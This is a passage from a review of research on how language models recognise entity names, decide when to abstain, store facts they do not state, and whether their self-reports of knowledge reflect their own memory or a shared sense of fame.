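Here a score of 1 means that abstention falls all the way to its level for known names. Rescue tests whether an effect passes through the signal. The researchers first make a change at an earlier layer, which lowers abstention on the unknown questions from U to E. They leave that change in place, restore the signal to its natural value at a later layer, and measure the new rate R:

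rescue = (R − E) / (U − E)

For example, out of 400 pairs, Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 120 of the known questions and 299 of the unknown ones. Installing the signal raised abstentions on the known questions to 280, for an installation score of (280 − 120) / (299 − 120) = 160 / 179, or 0.89. Removing it lowered abstentions on the unknown questions only to 287, for a removal score of 12 / 179, or 0.07. An earlier change lowered abstentions on the unknown questions from 299 to 249, and restoring the signal raised them to 262, for a rescue score of 13 / 50, or 0.26.

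The signal in that example is a direction, not an autoencoder latent. Che and Li computed it as the difference between the average activations for known names and for unknown names at layer 15. Such a direction is called dense because it can involve every number in the list. They made one for Llama and another for Gemma 2 2B so they could tell whether a problem lay with the published latents or with the whole idea of a familiarity signal.

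| Signal | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, "unknown" latent | 0.12 | 0.07 | Not tested |
| Gemma, "known" latent | 0.05 | 0.20 | Not tested |
| Gemma, dense direction | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Llama, dense direction | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Pythia, singular or plural subject | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The last row checks the method. It uses 147 latents in a very small Pythia model that track whether a subject is singular or plural, and measures how strongly the model prefers "is" to "are". These latents score highly on all three tests, so the tests do not always give low scores.

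Swapping the published latents transferred little of the difference between known and unknown names, but with only 148 pairs for Gemma, the estimates are imprecise. The "unknown" latent's installation score of 0.12 amounts to five more abstentions out of the 41 that separate the two sets of questions, and its 95% interval runs from −0.10 to 0.34. The latent may account for none of the difference or for up to a third of it, but almost certainly not for most of it.

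The dense directions have opposite patterns of effects in Llama and Gemma. In Llama, giving a known name the value of an unknown one makes the model abstain nearly as much as it does for an unknown name, but giving an unknown name the value of a known one barely reduces abstention. This would happen if several signals could each trigger a refusal, because removing one would leave the others in place. In Gemma, giving an unknown name the known value eliminates more than half of the difference in abstention between known and unknown names, while giving a known name the unknown value reproduces only about a quarter of it. This would happen if a refusal required several signals at once, because removing any one would prevent it but adding one would not be enough to cause it. Che and Li do not establish which components are involved in either model.

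### Detecting without controlling

Two other studies from 2026 found signals that separate real names from invented ones well but are poor at steering the model's answers. Galeone and colleagues tested the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 50 questions about invented things and 50 about real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two sets perfectly. When they multiplied the activation of a latent that responds to unfamiliar names by up to fifty, Gemma refused no more often. When they instead used the difference between the average activations for invented and real things as a steering direction, Gemma refused less often and fabricated more.

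To explain this, Galeone and colleagues built a second direction by taking the output weights for words that often begin a refusal, such as "cannot", and subtracting those for words that begin an answer, such as "The". They compared the two directions using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine was −0.06, whereas two random directions in a space this large would typically give a value within about 0.02 of zero. A direction made from other word lists, one of which contained cautious openings such as "Unfortunately", gave 0.12. The researchers conclude that detecting an invented name and refusing to answer are separate processes in the model.

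This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The value of 0.12 comes from comparing two hand-picked lists of words. "I" counts towards caution in one and refusal in the other, but "It" is on opposite sides of the two lists, so the choice of words affects the angle. More importantly, a signal can cause a refusal without pointing towards refusal. Later layers can read one direction and write another, just as a slider for Michael Jordan can raise a slider for basketball. Galeone and colleagues found that the angle does not predict which behaviours are easy to steer. They could completely control how Gemma formatted its output, even though the cosine there, measured the same way, was also near chance.

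Llama 3.2 1B shows the same thing. Its cosine for the directions made from word lists was 0.20, yet in a small test it refused every question about invented things and answered questions about real ones. Some information about the names must have affected whether it refused. Galeone and colleagues accept this and suggest that the information takes a route their directions don't capture.

They did have some success after rotating the direction built from cautious openings 15 degrees towards the refusal direction. Adding the rotated direction raised Gemma's refusals from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for more plausible ones. Gemma needlessly refused only one of 55 questions about real things. But it is hard to attribute these results to the rotation, because they did not report results for the unrotated direction on the same questions. In an earlier trial on 20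 invented things, the unrotated direction produced 17 refusals and the rotated one 18.

Vicentino (2026), in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, repeated the search for recognition latents on Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model that reasons before it answers. The best latent separated known from unknown names across entity types with an AUROC of 0.81, and the signal was again strongest in the middle layers. Steering with that latent did not make the model better at choosing when to refuse.

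Vicentino then switched off 200 latents together, about 0.3% of the total. This changed the model's behaviour far more than switching off 200 random ones. On known entities, wrong answers rose from 62% to 77%, right answers fell from 8% to none, and the remaining replies, presumably mostly abstentions, fell from 30% to 23%. Switching off the latents may have weakened something that restrains guessing, but the model also lost its few right answers, so the intervention may have just damaged recall.

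### Why a weak result is not a disproof

In Che and Li's experiments, Llama abstained on 75% of the questions about unknown entities and 30% of those about known ones. Gemma abstained on 58% and 30%. The questions in each pair were of the same type, so the difference must come from the names and from what the model retrieved when it processed them. Something related to familiarity therefore affects whether these models answer. The weak results concern particular signals proposed to explain this effect.

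A single latent is a particularly narrow candidate for the signal, because an autoencoder can split one property among many latents, leaving each with little of the effect. Che and Li have an example involving correct answers instead of refusals. They asked about things under a common name or a rare one, such as the video game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation "BFP4F". Across 500 pairs, using the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 percentage points. Keeping the rare name but copying in all the activations from the last token of the common name raised it by 10.6 points. Copying only the value of the "known" latent changed it by −0.2 points, so that latent held almost none of the useful information at that token.

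Changing a signal at only one token can also understate how much it matters. As a check, Che and Li fitted a direction to prompts that told Gemma either to answer or to refuse. Setting it to a value typical of refusal raised refusals by 29 percentage points, so the direction can control refusals at natural strength. Removing it at one layer and token lowered refusals by only 6 points, but removing it at all layers and tokens lowered them by 45.

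The same reasoning may reconcile the two studies of the Gemma latents. Refusals fell sharply when Ferrando and colleagues removed the "unknown" direction from the entire model, but hardly at all when Che and Li changed the latent at a single token. Both results could be right if the model relies on that direction in many places, or if other computations also use it.

A dense direction also gives strong control in a more recent model. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested 12 models on Polish names, and only Gemma 4 12B declined questions on its own. Adding a familiarity direction at a single layer could raise its refusal rate for well-known names from 24% to 100%, or lower the rate for unknown names from 73% to zero. The refusal rate changed steadily with the strength of the added direction, unlike the erratic replies about Leo Barnhorst. These results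 show that the direction can control refusals, but it may not be what normally causes them.

Brzezinka also studied refusals without intervening on the model. Among 42 well-known athletes, Gemma refused to answer about seven, mostly those whose names looked least familiar in its activations. A measure of how widely activity spread across a layer separated these seven from the others with an AUROC of 0.96. Among unfamiliar athletes, the same measure predicted refusals with an AUROC of only about 0.6, which is hard to distinguish from guessing, while activations in later layers predicted them well. This fits the account of Haiku, in which a sufficiently familiar name cancels a refusal, but it means something other than familiarity determines which unfamiliar athletes Gemma tries to answer questions about. The result for well-known athletes needs repeating because it rests on only seven refusals.

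Much weaker steering can also change how often a model abstains. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma 3 27B with directions 1.5% to 6% as large as its residual stream, compared with about 200% for the Gemma 2 latents. The model answered multiple-choice questions that included a fifth option to abstain. It abstained less often when steered towards high confidence and more often when steered towards low confidence. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), steering Gemma 4 31B towards low confidence also raised abstention.

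The signal in these experiments was confidence in an answer, which can be low even when every name in the question is famous. Kumaran and colleagues also chose their examples by comparing the model's confidence in its best answer with its confidence in abstaining. The model gave the option to abstain an average probability of 27% on the low-confidence examples and 12% on the high-confidence ones. The direction may therefore represent a tendency to abstain as well as a lack of confidence, which would make the effect less surprising.

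Almost all the experiments on names used questions that presuppose the person or thing exists, such as who directed a film or where a player was born. Only "Are you sure you know X?" asked about recognition directly, and the published latents had little effect there, even when Ferrando and colleagues artificially raised them. An obvious next experiment would be to ask "Is X real?" about known, obscure and invented names, then swap the whole list of activations at the end of each name. If the answers changed with the activations, they would depend on what the model computed about the name, not just on the wording of the question.

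## Does recognising a name mean knowing facts about it?

A model can recognise a name without knowing the facts about it, even though it learns both from the same text. Brzezinka measured recognition and knowledge separately for the same 42 famous Polish athletes. The Bielik models' activations separate these athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, but the smaller models often credit them with achievements they never had, including a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski.

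Each model described every athlete five times, each time in one sentence of at most 64 tokens. Claude Opus 4.8 graded the answers under two sets of rules. Under the strict rules, it judged only whether an answer was factually correct, with no allowance for answers that hit the length limit. Any verdict the program could not read counted as a fail. Under the lenient rules, an answer had to get the person's identity and sport right and invent no significant achievement, but it could omit details or stop mid-sentence.

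| Bielik model | Probe's AUROC, famous vs invented | Strict: all five answers right | Lenient: all five right | Lenient: at least three right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.99 | 0 of 42 | 6 | 19 |
| 4.5B | 1.00 | 2 | 16 | 36 |
| 7B | 0.99 | 10 | 24 | 34 |
| 11B | 1.00 | 19 | 33 | 41 |

Requiring all five answers to be right is demanding, since a model with an independent 80% chance on each answer would get all five right only about a third of the time. But the counts rise steeply with model size under every rule, apart from a dip of two athletes in the last column, so the choice of rule does not explain the trend. The judge could still have gaps in its knowledge of Polish sport. Brzezinka read 615 of the lenient verdicts and found only two that looked wrong or doubtful, but no judge from another model family has checked the results.

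The recognition scores are already close to the maximum, which may make the contrast look sharper than it is. Telling a national star from an invented name is easy, and a test with names at many levels of fame might show that recognition also improves with model size. Even so, the smallest model recognised names almost perfectly but described no athlete fully correctly under the strict rules. Two Gemma 4 models showed a similar gap. Their probes separated famous from obscure names with an average AUROC of 0.94 across the four categories, but the models described only three and seven of the 42 famous athletes correctly.

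This gap could arise because a person's name appears in the training text more often than any single fact about them. Nearly every article about Lewandowski repeats his name, but only some mention any particular title. A model could therefore learn to recognise the name long before it learns what he has won.

The Bielik models also almost never admitted ignorance. Of their 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes, two were refusals and one was hedged. Both refusals came from the largest model, one about an obscure athlete and the other about an invented one. The prompt asked for a one-sentence answer, which may have discouraged refusals, but it cannot be the only cause, because Gemma 4 12B, given the same prompt, declined all five times for 28 of the 42 obscure athletes and 24 of the 42 invented ones. Brzezinka attributes Bielik's behaviour to how developers trained the models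 to respond.

### Right and wrong answers about famous people

If the recognition signal also measured reliability, it should separate the famous athletes that a model described correctly from those it got wrong. Brzezinka tested this for each model under the lenient rules, with pass marks of three, four and five correct answers out of five. Eight of the twelve combinations of model and pass mark had at least eight athletes in each group. In those eight, the better of the two measures of how widely activity spreads gave AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.78, and linear probes gave 0.58 to 0.93.

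The 0.93 came from the largest model and rests on only nine athletes whom the model described wrongly. In the smallest model, the most even split had 23 athletes wrong and 19 right. The probe scored 0.58 there, lower than the 0.68 it got when Brzezinka shuffled the labels at random. Choosing the best layer also inflates these scores, so most of them are weak evidence of any signal.

This is harder than spotting an invented name for three reasons. All 42 athletes are famous, so they probably differ much less in familiarity than real and invented names do. A description can also fail on one detail, such as a medal, and a signal for the whole name may carry no information about that detail. Finally, a model chooses its words partly at random, so the same activations at the end of the prompt can lead to a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. Whether an athlete passes therefore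 depends partly on chance.

Comparing several answers avoids some of these problems. Semantic entropy, the measure of disagreement mentioned earlier, groups answers by meaning and calculates how evenly they are spread across the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Suppose that, of a model's five answers about a person, three describe him in different words as a footballer, one as a ski jumper and one as a cyclist. The shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the entropy is 0.95. It would be 0 if all five answers agreed and 1.61 if they all differed.

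The average for famous athletes fell from 0.91 in the smallest Bielik model to 0.26 in the largest. For obscure athletes, it stayed between 1.25 and 1.49. For invented athletes, it fell from 1.42 to 0.97, so the larger models described them somewhat more consistently.

Semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.87 in the three larger models. Brzezinka contrasts this with the weak results from activations, but the comparison is unfair because the activation tests used only the 42 famous athletes, while the semantic entropy test used all 126, of whom 84 were obscure or invented. Semantic entropy could score well merely by separating the famous athletes from the rest.

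### The long tail

Researchers use the term "long tail" for the many people, places and things that each appear in only a few documents. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues measured how a model's accuracy depends on the number of relevant documents in its training data. They counted a document as relevant if it mentioned the entities in both the question and its answer, so for a question about who directed a film, it had to name both the film and the director.

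Accuracy rose with this count across several sets of questions and training texts, in models with up to 176 billion weights. Kandpal and colleagues also found evidence that the relationship was causal. Larger models did better on rare facts, but they estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with little support in the training text. Letting a model look up documents reduced this dependence on training.

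Most developers do not publish their training data, so researchers often use an entity's popularity, such as the number of views its Wikipedia page gets, as a substitute for how often it appears in that data. Mallen and colleagues reported in 2023 that models recall more facts about popular entities, and later studies still use their question set, PopQA. *Head-to-Tail* (2023) sorted entities into popular, middling and obscure groups, and found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B were less accurate on the less popular groups. But even for a group of extremely popular entities, GPT-4 answered only 46% of the questions correctly and Llama 2 only 19%. The models would have recognised those names easily, so a failure to recognise them does not explain the missing facts.

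An entity's popularity made more difference than how common the kind of fact was. *Head-to-Tail* suggests that this is because uncommon kinds of fact are often recorded only for popular entities, about which the training data contain more information of every kind.

Models have grown much larger since then. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored nearly all the Wikipedia facts in the test, but that Gemini 3 Pro still recalled facts from little-visited pages less often. In the strongest models, rarity may therefore now affect retrieval more than storage, at least for facts in Wikipedia.

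Smaller models probably still lack many of the facts altogether. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined wrong answers to which a model had given at least 95% probability, and checked where the right answer ranked among the possible next tokens. The median rank was 5 or 6 for common knowledge. For the lesser-known subjects in PopQA, it was 16 in an 8-billion-weight Qwen model and 42 in Mistral 7B. In about a third of Mistral's errors on PopQA, the right answer was not in the top hundred. A right answer in sixth place suggests that the model has some memory of the fact but gives another answer a higher probability, whereas one in 42nd place could be there only because it is the right kind of word.

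Rarity also affects tasks that require more than stating a fact. *CommonWhy* (2026) used questions that require everyday reasoning about causes, and built its popular and obscure sets from the same general rules so that only the popularity of the entities varied. Models did worse on the obscure set. Even answers with the right conclusion contained false factual claims, and this problem was worse for obscure entities.

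In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), models chose well-known wrong options over less familiar correct ones in multiple-choice tests. Changing the popularity of the wrong options for the same questions caused large swings in accuracy. A model can therefore get a question about a famous thing right because the answer is familiar, without knowing the fact.

### What models choose to tell

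A fixed list of questions can miss much of what a model knows about a name. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, instead asked 20 models to list every fact they knew about an entity, and to return an empty list if they did not know it. They took the entities from Wikipedia and checked the statements against the Wikipedia article and up to 20 web pages for each one. They also measured how many of the facts in those sources a model had stated. These are the results for five of the models:

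| Model | Statements that the sources supported | Facts in the sources that the model stated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 83% | 9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 45% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39% | 35% |

The sources are incomplete, so an unsupported statement is not necessarily false, and the second column is best used to compare models. The sources contradicted 5% of GPT-5.4's statements and 18% of Llama 4 Scout's.

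Larger models generally had better combined scores. Among the ten open models, the score correlated at 0.85 with the logarithm of model size. Reasoning had less consistent effects. When Giordano and Razniewski raised Claude Opus 4.6 from low to high reasoning effort, the share of source facts it stated rose from 17% to 31%, but the share of its statements that the sources supported fell from 71% to 54%. It also returned empty lists for 15 of the 500 entities, down from 90. More effort seems to have made Opus more likely to state facts, including doubtful ones. The extra effort made little difference to GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

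The effect of popularity also depended on the model. A smaller, earlier experiment divided the entities into three groups by how many statements Wikidata had about them. GPT-5.4 gave 34% of the source facts for the two less popular groups and 47% for the most popular. But the sources supported slightly more of its statements about the least popular group, at 69% against 62%. In this test, GPT-5.4 mainly left out facts about obscure entities, and the statements it did make about them were no less reliable. DeepSeek V3.2 improved on both measures as popularity rose, while Llama 4 Scout gave only about 9% of the facts for every group.

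A model may return an empty list even when it has facts about the entity. GPT-5.4 returned empty lists for 32 of 100 people, but for at most 16 of 100 entities in any other category. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that it deliberately withheld information about people, perhaps as a side effect of safety training. If so, researchers who tested only people could mistake caution about privacy for a gap in the model's memory.

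### Can invented names stand in for rare ones?

Writing thousands of questions about rare things is hard because someone has to establish the right answers. Invented names are much easier to produce, and any specific fact a model gives about them is wrong. Jung and Gonen therefore tested whether models treat invented names the way they treat rare real ones. They measured how often eight models abstained on four kinds of question, each asked about both terms and entities, for a total of 64 combinations.

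Across these combinations, the abstention rate for invented names correlated at 0.755 with the rate for rare names, but only at 0.322 with the rate for common names. Squaring these correlations shows that the rate for invented names would account for about 57% of the variation in the rate for rare names and about 10% of the variation in the rate for common names. This fits the Bielik study, where activations separated famous athletes from obscure ones much better than they separated obscure athletes from invented ones.

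The correlation does not mean that models abstain equally often on invented and rare names. If one model declined 90% of questions about invented names and 50% of those about rare ones, and other models showed the same difference, the correlation would still be perfect. Some of the correlation may also arise because some models decline more often in general. But that tendency should affect common names too, and the correlation was much weaker there.

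Invented names can therefore show roughly how readily a model answers questions about rare things, but not how often its answers are right. Any location a model gives for an invented conference is wrong, but it may have learned the correct location of a small real one.

Giordano and Razniewski also included a hundred invented entities, such as the "Valdora Strait". GPT-5.4 stated facts for 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91, although the prompt instructed all three to return an empty list for anything they did not know. Some of the names were deliberately absurd, so the rates might be higher for a fully plausible set. Llama's result is the most striking because it stated so few of the facts about real entities. It usually returned a short list rather than an empty one.

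### Confidence when the facts run out

A model that cannot recall a rare fact can still indicate that it may be wrong, if its confidence falls along with its accuracy. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues reported that models can largely predict whether they know the answer to a question. The model estimates this probability, which they called P(IK) for "probability that I know", from the question, before it proposes an answer.

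A related score, P(True), is the probability a model gives to the word "True" when asked whether a proposed answer to a question is correct. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) found that P(True) ranked answers to hard factual questions better than the model's probability of producing them did. They also asked models to state their confidence as a number, but these numbers performed poorly. Models had already tended to overstate their confidence on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI published in 2024.

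AA-Omniscience, the test of factual recall mentioned earlier, measures confidence by whether a model answers at all. As Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe, it tells models to answer only if they are confident, since abstaining is better than being wrong. The original version had 6,000 questions that only an expert should be able to answer. Its net score is the one described earlier, correct minus incorrect answers, here multiplied by 100. A second measure, the hallucination rate, asks what a model does when it does not give the right answer:

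hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + abstained)

For example, a model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 10 incorrectly, and declines the other 30, has a net score of 50 and a hallucination rate of 10/40, or 25%. If it had guessed wrongly on those 30 instead of declining, its net score would be 20 and its hallucination rate 100%, but its accuracy would still be 60%.

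When Jackson and colleagues launched the test in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, 4.8. By autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 44, according to Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, published in October 2026, removed questions that had become too easy. The table compares two models from each version. Some of its figures are approximate, calculated from the published scores.

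| Model | Version | Correct | Incorrect | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | Original | 39% | 49% | −10 | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Original | 36% | 31% | 5 | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 46 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 54 | 11% |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model on this version, but when it did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer rather than declining about seven times in ten. Gemini 4 Carbon recalled fewer facts but was much better at declining when it could not recall the answer. The newer models know far more than those of 2025, but they vary in how well they recognise the limits of their knowledge.

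MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate on the original questions, at 1%. It declined to answer nearly all of them and probably could have answered few of them correctly.

These questions vary in subject and difficulty, and a model may decline to answer one because of the fact requested, even if it recognises every name in the question. To do that, the model would need some signal about whether it can recall the particular fact, as well as recognising the names.

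### Signals about the fact

Such a signal would have helped Claude 3.5 Haiku when it recognised Andrej Karpathy but could not name one of his papers. One candidate is the latent mentioned earlier, which separated right from wrong answers in the first-generation Gemma 2B with an AUROC of 0.73. Researchers measured it after the whole question, when a model can combine the name with the fact requested. They excluded questions that Gemma declined to answer, so the score reflects only how well the latent separated right answers from errors.

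Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, looked for a stronger signal with linear probes. They collected several facts about each of many footballers, films, cities and songs, and gave models prompts such as "The director of the movie Inception is". They then checked where each token of the right answer ranked among the model's predictions. They called a fact known if more of the answer's tokens were in the top 500 than in the bottom 30% of the vocabulary, and forgotten if the reverse was true.

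By this definition, Gemma 2 2B knew at least one fact and had forgotten at least one other for about half of the entities (1,865 of 3,669). A signal with only one value per name would misclassify at least one fact about each of these entities. A probe on the activations at the end of the prompt separated known from forgotten facts with an AUROC of about 0.90 in both Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the Pythia family, the AUROC rose from 0.55 in a model with 70 million weights to about 0.85 in one with 12 billion.

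The definition of "known" is generous, since it includes a token in 400th place, which the model would almost never produce. Facts between the two extremes are left out. The probe therefore learned to separate answers that the model rated as at least possible from those it rated as very unlikely, which is easier than predicting whether the model's actual answer will be right.

The probe might also have done well without any information about the particular fact, by combining how familiar the name is with how predictable that kind of fact is. A better test would compare different facts about the same entity and check whether the probe does better than the average for each kind of fact. Accuracy fell only modestly when Tamoyan and colleagues changed the prompt, from 82% to 79% after an unrelated sentence and to 76% when a question came before the statement. But it fell to 65% when the prompt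 began with other facts about the same entity. Those extra facts should not change what the weights store about the requested fact, so the probe was partly measuring something else.

### Facts that models store but do not say

Gekhman and colleagues came closer to isolating knowledge of the fact by comparing different answers to the same question. The name is the same in every comparison, so its familiarity cannot explain why one answer scores higher than another. They used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each from Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They added the dataset's correct answer if it was not in the sample.

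They defined a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer gets the higher score:

K = pairs ranked correctly / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

K depends on how the answers are scored. External scores use the probabilities the model gives to words, including P(True). An internal score applies a linear probe to the model's activations after it has processed the question and a proposed answer. If the internal score gives a higher K than the external scores, the model has what Gekhman and colleagues call hidden knowledge.

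One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma gave BMW a probability of 0.76 and Volvo only 0.012. Two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones made eight pairs. When the answers were ranked by Gemma's probability of producing them, "Volvo" came above three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so K was 3/8. The probe ranked both right answers above all four wrong ones, for a K of 8/8. Gemma never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

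On average across the three models, the probe's K was 40% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, mainly because P(True) worked well in Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. The activations seem to contain information about these facts that the models could not use to answer.

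The probe's success in those cases could have another cause. The researchers had added the right answer themselves, so it was often the only candidate the model had not generated. If such answers differ in form from generated ones, a probe might pick them out by form alone. However, the probe was trained mostly on answers that the models did generate, so there is no obvious reason it would favour an unlikely one.

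The hidden knowledge had limited practical use. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. When Gekhman and colleagues added the right answer wherever it was missing, accuracy with the same probe reached 32.0%. The models had often failed to generate a correct answer that the probe would have scored highest.

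## Does the answer come from the model's own memory or from a guess about fame?

When a model says it has heard of Michael Jordan, it may be using what it has stored about him or guessing that any language model must know of someone so famous. Both methods give the same answer for him and for most other names, because models learn from much the same text, so names that are common in one model's training data tend to be common in another's. A model could therefore answer existence questions well by estimating fame, in which case its answers would be weak evidence about its own memory.

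Some clues to fame are in the question itself. A person described as a Nobel laureate, for example, is probably well known, whatever their name. Other clues come from the model's weights, since a model can learn that most people have heard of Jordan. That is also memory, but only of how well known he is, and the model could have it without being able to recall anything else about him.

The recognition signals found inside models don't settle whether the answer comes from memory or from a guess about fame. Ferrando and colleagues describe the latents they found in Gemma as a form of "self-knowledge", because they separate names about which the model can recall facts from names about which it can't. A latent that represented "well-known player" would separate nearly the same names. Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses questions about unfamiliar people, say the circuit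 they found may reflect some awareness of what Haiku knows, or just a plausible guess, based on the name, about what Haiku is likely to know.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes a standard for such cases, although its experiment concerns the randomness setting of a model's output, not facts. A model with special access to its own state should report that state more accurately than a different model with the same outside information. Suppose two models are asked about 100 names, and for 90 of them, either both models know the name or neither does. If the second model reported its own memory, it would be right about the first model's memory 90% of the time. Only the other ten names, each known to just one of the models, can show whether the first model's answers depend on its own memory.

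### Which of these do you know more about?

*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, by Bojie Li and Noah Shi, is the largest study of this question and appeared in July 2026. It introduces NameRank, a measure of how widely known a name is among language models. Li and Shi asked 36 models about each of 4,685 people, projects and other things, with a short description to identify each one. Another model judged whether each answer contained a correct, specific fact that the description did not reveal. An entity's NameRank is the share of the 36 models that passed. Gold medallists from the International Mathematical Olympiad averaged 0.12, or about four models in 36, while working researchers averaged 0.40 and named machine-learning methods 0.92.

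The models largely agreed about which entities they knew. The entity in question explained 56% of the variation in their verdicts, and the model answering explained only 9%. For most names, a guess based on fame is therefore a good substitute for the model's own memory, and only a careful test can tell the two apart.

For that test, Li and Shi chose 400 of the real entities and added 30 fabricated ones. They showed 3,350 pairs to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked which of the two each model knew more specific, verifiable facts about. A model could also answer that it knew both equally well or recognised neither. To turn the choices into a ranking, they used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each entity a strength s:

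P(i is chosen over j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

If two entities have strengths of 3 and 1, the model should choose the stronger one three times out of four. The procedure finds the strengths that best fit all the choices, with an extra term for ties. Li and Shi compared the resulting rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are in the same order and about 0 when they are unrelated.

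| What the self-reported ranking was compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|
| NameRank, using the three models' rankings combined | 0.83 |
| NameRank, for each model separately | 0.53 to 0.61 |
| The rankings reported by the other two models | 0.90 to 0.91 |
| The model's own answers, for entities it knows | −0.09 to 0.04 |

Each model's reports about itself matched the other models' self-reports far better than they matched what it had said about the entities. Li and Shi conclude that the models were reporting a shared impression of fame rather than consulting their own knowledge.

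### Problems with the near-zero correlation

That conclusion relies heavily on the last row of the table, which depends on how the study scored a model's own answers. Li and Shi used a graded score, based on how much of a reference text the answer covered and how accurate it was. A graded score can rank the entities a model knows, which a pass-or-fail verdict cannot do because they would all pass. But the prompt limited answers to about 150 words. For a very famous person, that is a small part of what a model could say, and the answer loses marks if the reference text mentions other facts. Answers also tended to score lower when the reference text was full of specific details.

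Li and Shi say that these scores are not a scale of how deeply a model knows different entities, and they reject graded scoring for NameRank partly because it penalises a model for knowing facts that the reference omits. A model could report on its own memory perfectly and still show almost no correlation with such a score. Another sign of a problem is that when a model knew both entities in a pair, the one it chose had the higher score only 34–40% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if its choices were unrelated to the scores.

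Leaving out the entities a model did not know also removes the largest differences in its knowledge. This would weaken the correlation, just as height predicts basketball ability less well among professional players than among people in general. Each score comes from a single answer, whereas an entity's place in the self-reported ranking is based on about 16 comparisons on average, so random variation in the answers would pull the correlation towards zero.

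The agreement between different vendors' models fits either explanation. If GPT, Claude and Gemini were trained on similar text, they would rank names similarly even if each reported only on its own memory. The agreement would show that they were estimating fame only if their reports agreed more closely than their memories do, and the study has only the flawed scores for comparing those memories.

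Pairs in which fame and memory conflict are more informative. Li and Shi looked at cases where a model knew the less famous entity but had shown no knowledge of the more famous one. A model that went by fame should have chosen the more famous one, but none of the three did so in more than 9% of these pairs. GPT-5.5 chose the entity it knew in 65% of them, and the other two models did so in 36%. Otherwise, the models mostly said they recognised neither.

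These results are only suggestive, because each model had between 14 and 69 such pairs and the difference in fame was sometimes small. But they come closest to meeting the standard of comparing a model's memory with everyone else's, and they count against the claim that models only report fame. It seems more likely that fame and a model's own memory both affect the answer, and that a conflict between them makes the model more cautious.

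In 684 comparisons between a fabricated entity and one the model knew, a model chose the fabricated one only once. When both were fabricated, the models answered that they recognised neither at least 95% of the time. These results don't help to show whether the models relied on memory or guessed from fame, because a fabricated entity is neither famous nor in the model's memory.

Three large models from three companies also cannot represent all 36, and smaller models may be worse at reporting what they know. Another reason for care is that a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 did the planning, experiments and writing, while Li and Shi directed and reviewed the project by voice. This does not make the numbers wrong, and they have released the code and the models' responses. But the main text draws a firmer conclusion than the appendix supports, so an independent reanalysis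 would be worthwhile.

### Can another model predict the same mistakes?

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, compared models' knowledge more directly, using probes instead of self-reports. They put questions to Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and trained probes to predict whether a particular model would answer correctly. To predict Llama's results, for example, one probe read Llama's activations at the end of the question, while others read Qwen's or Gemma's activations for the same question. The measure of private knowledge is the advantage of the model's own activations:

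advantage = AUROC from its own activations − best AUROC from another model's

On the full sets of questions there was almost no advantage. Gemma was a partial exception, but its activations also predicted the other models' results well, so they may have been more informative in general.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) had reached a similar result with larger models. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, they trained Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B to predict which test questions each of the two had answered correctly. When the models were given the answers, Qwen predicted Llama's results better than Llama did. When they were given only the questions, the two did about equally well. Xiao and colleagues took this as evidence that models have little special knowledge of their own correctness.

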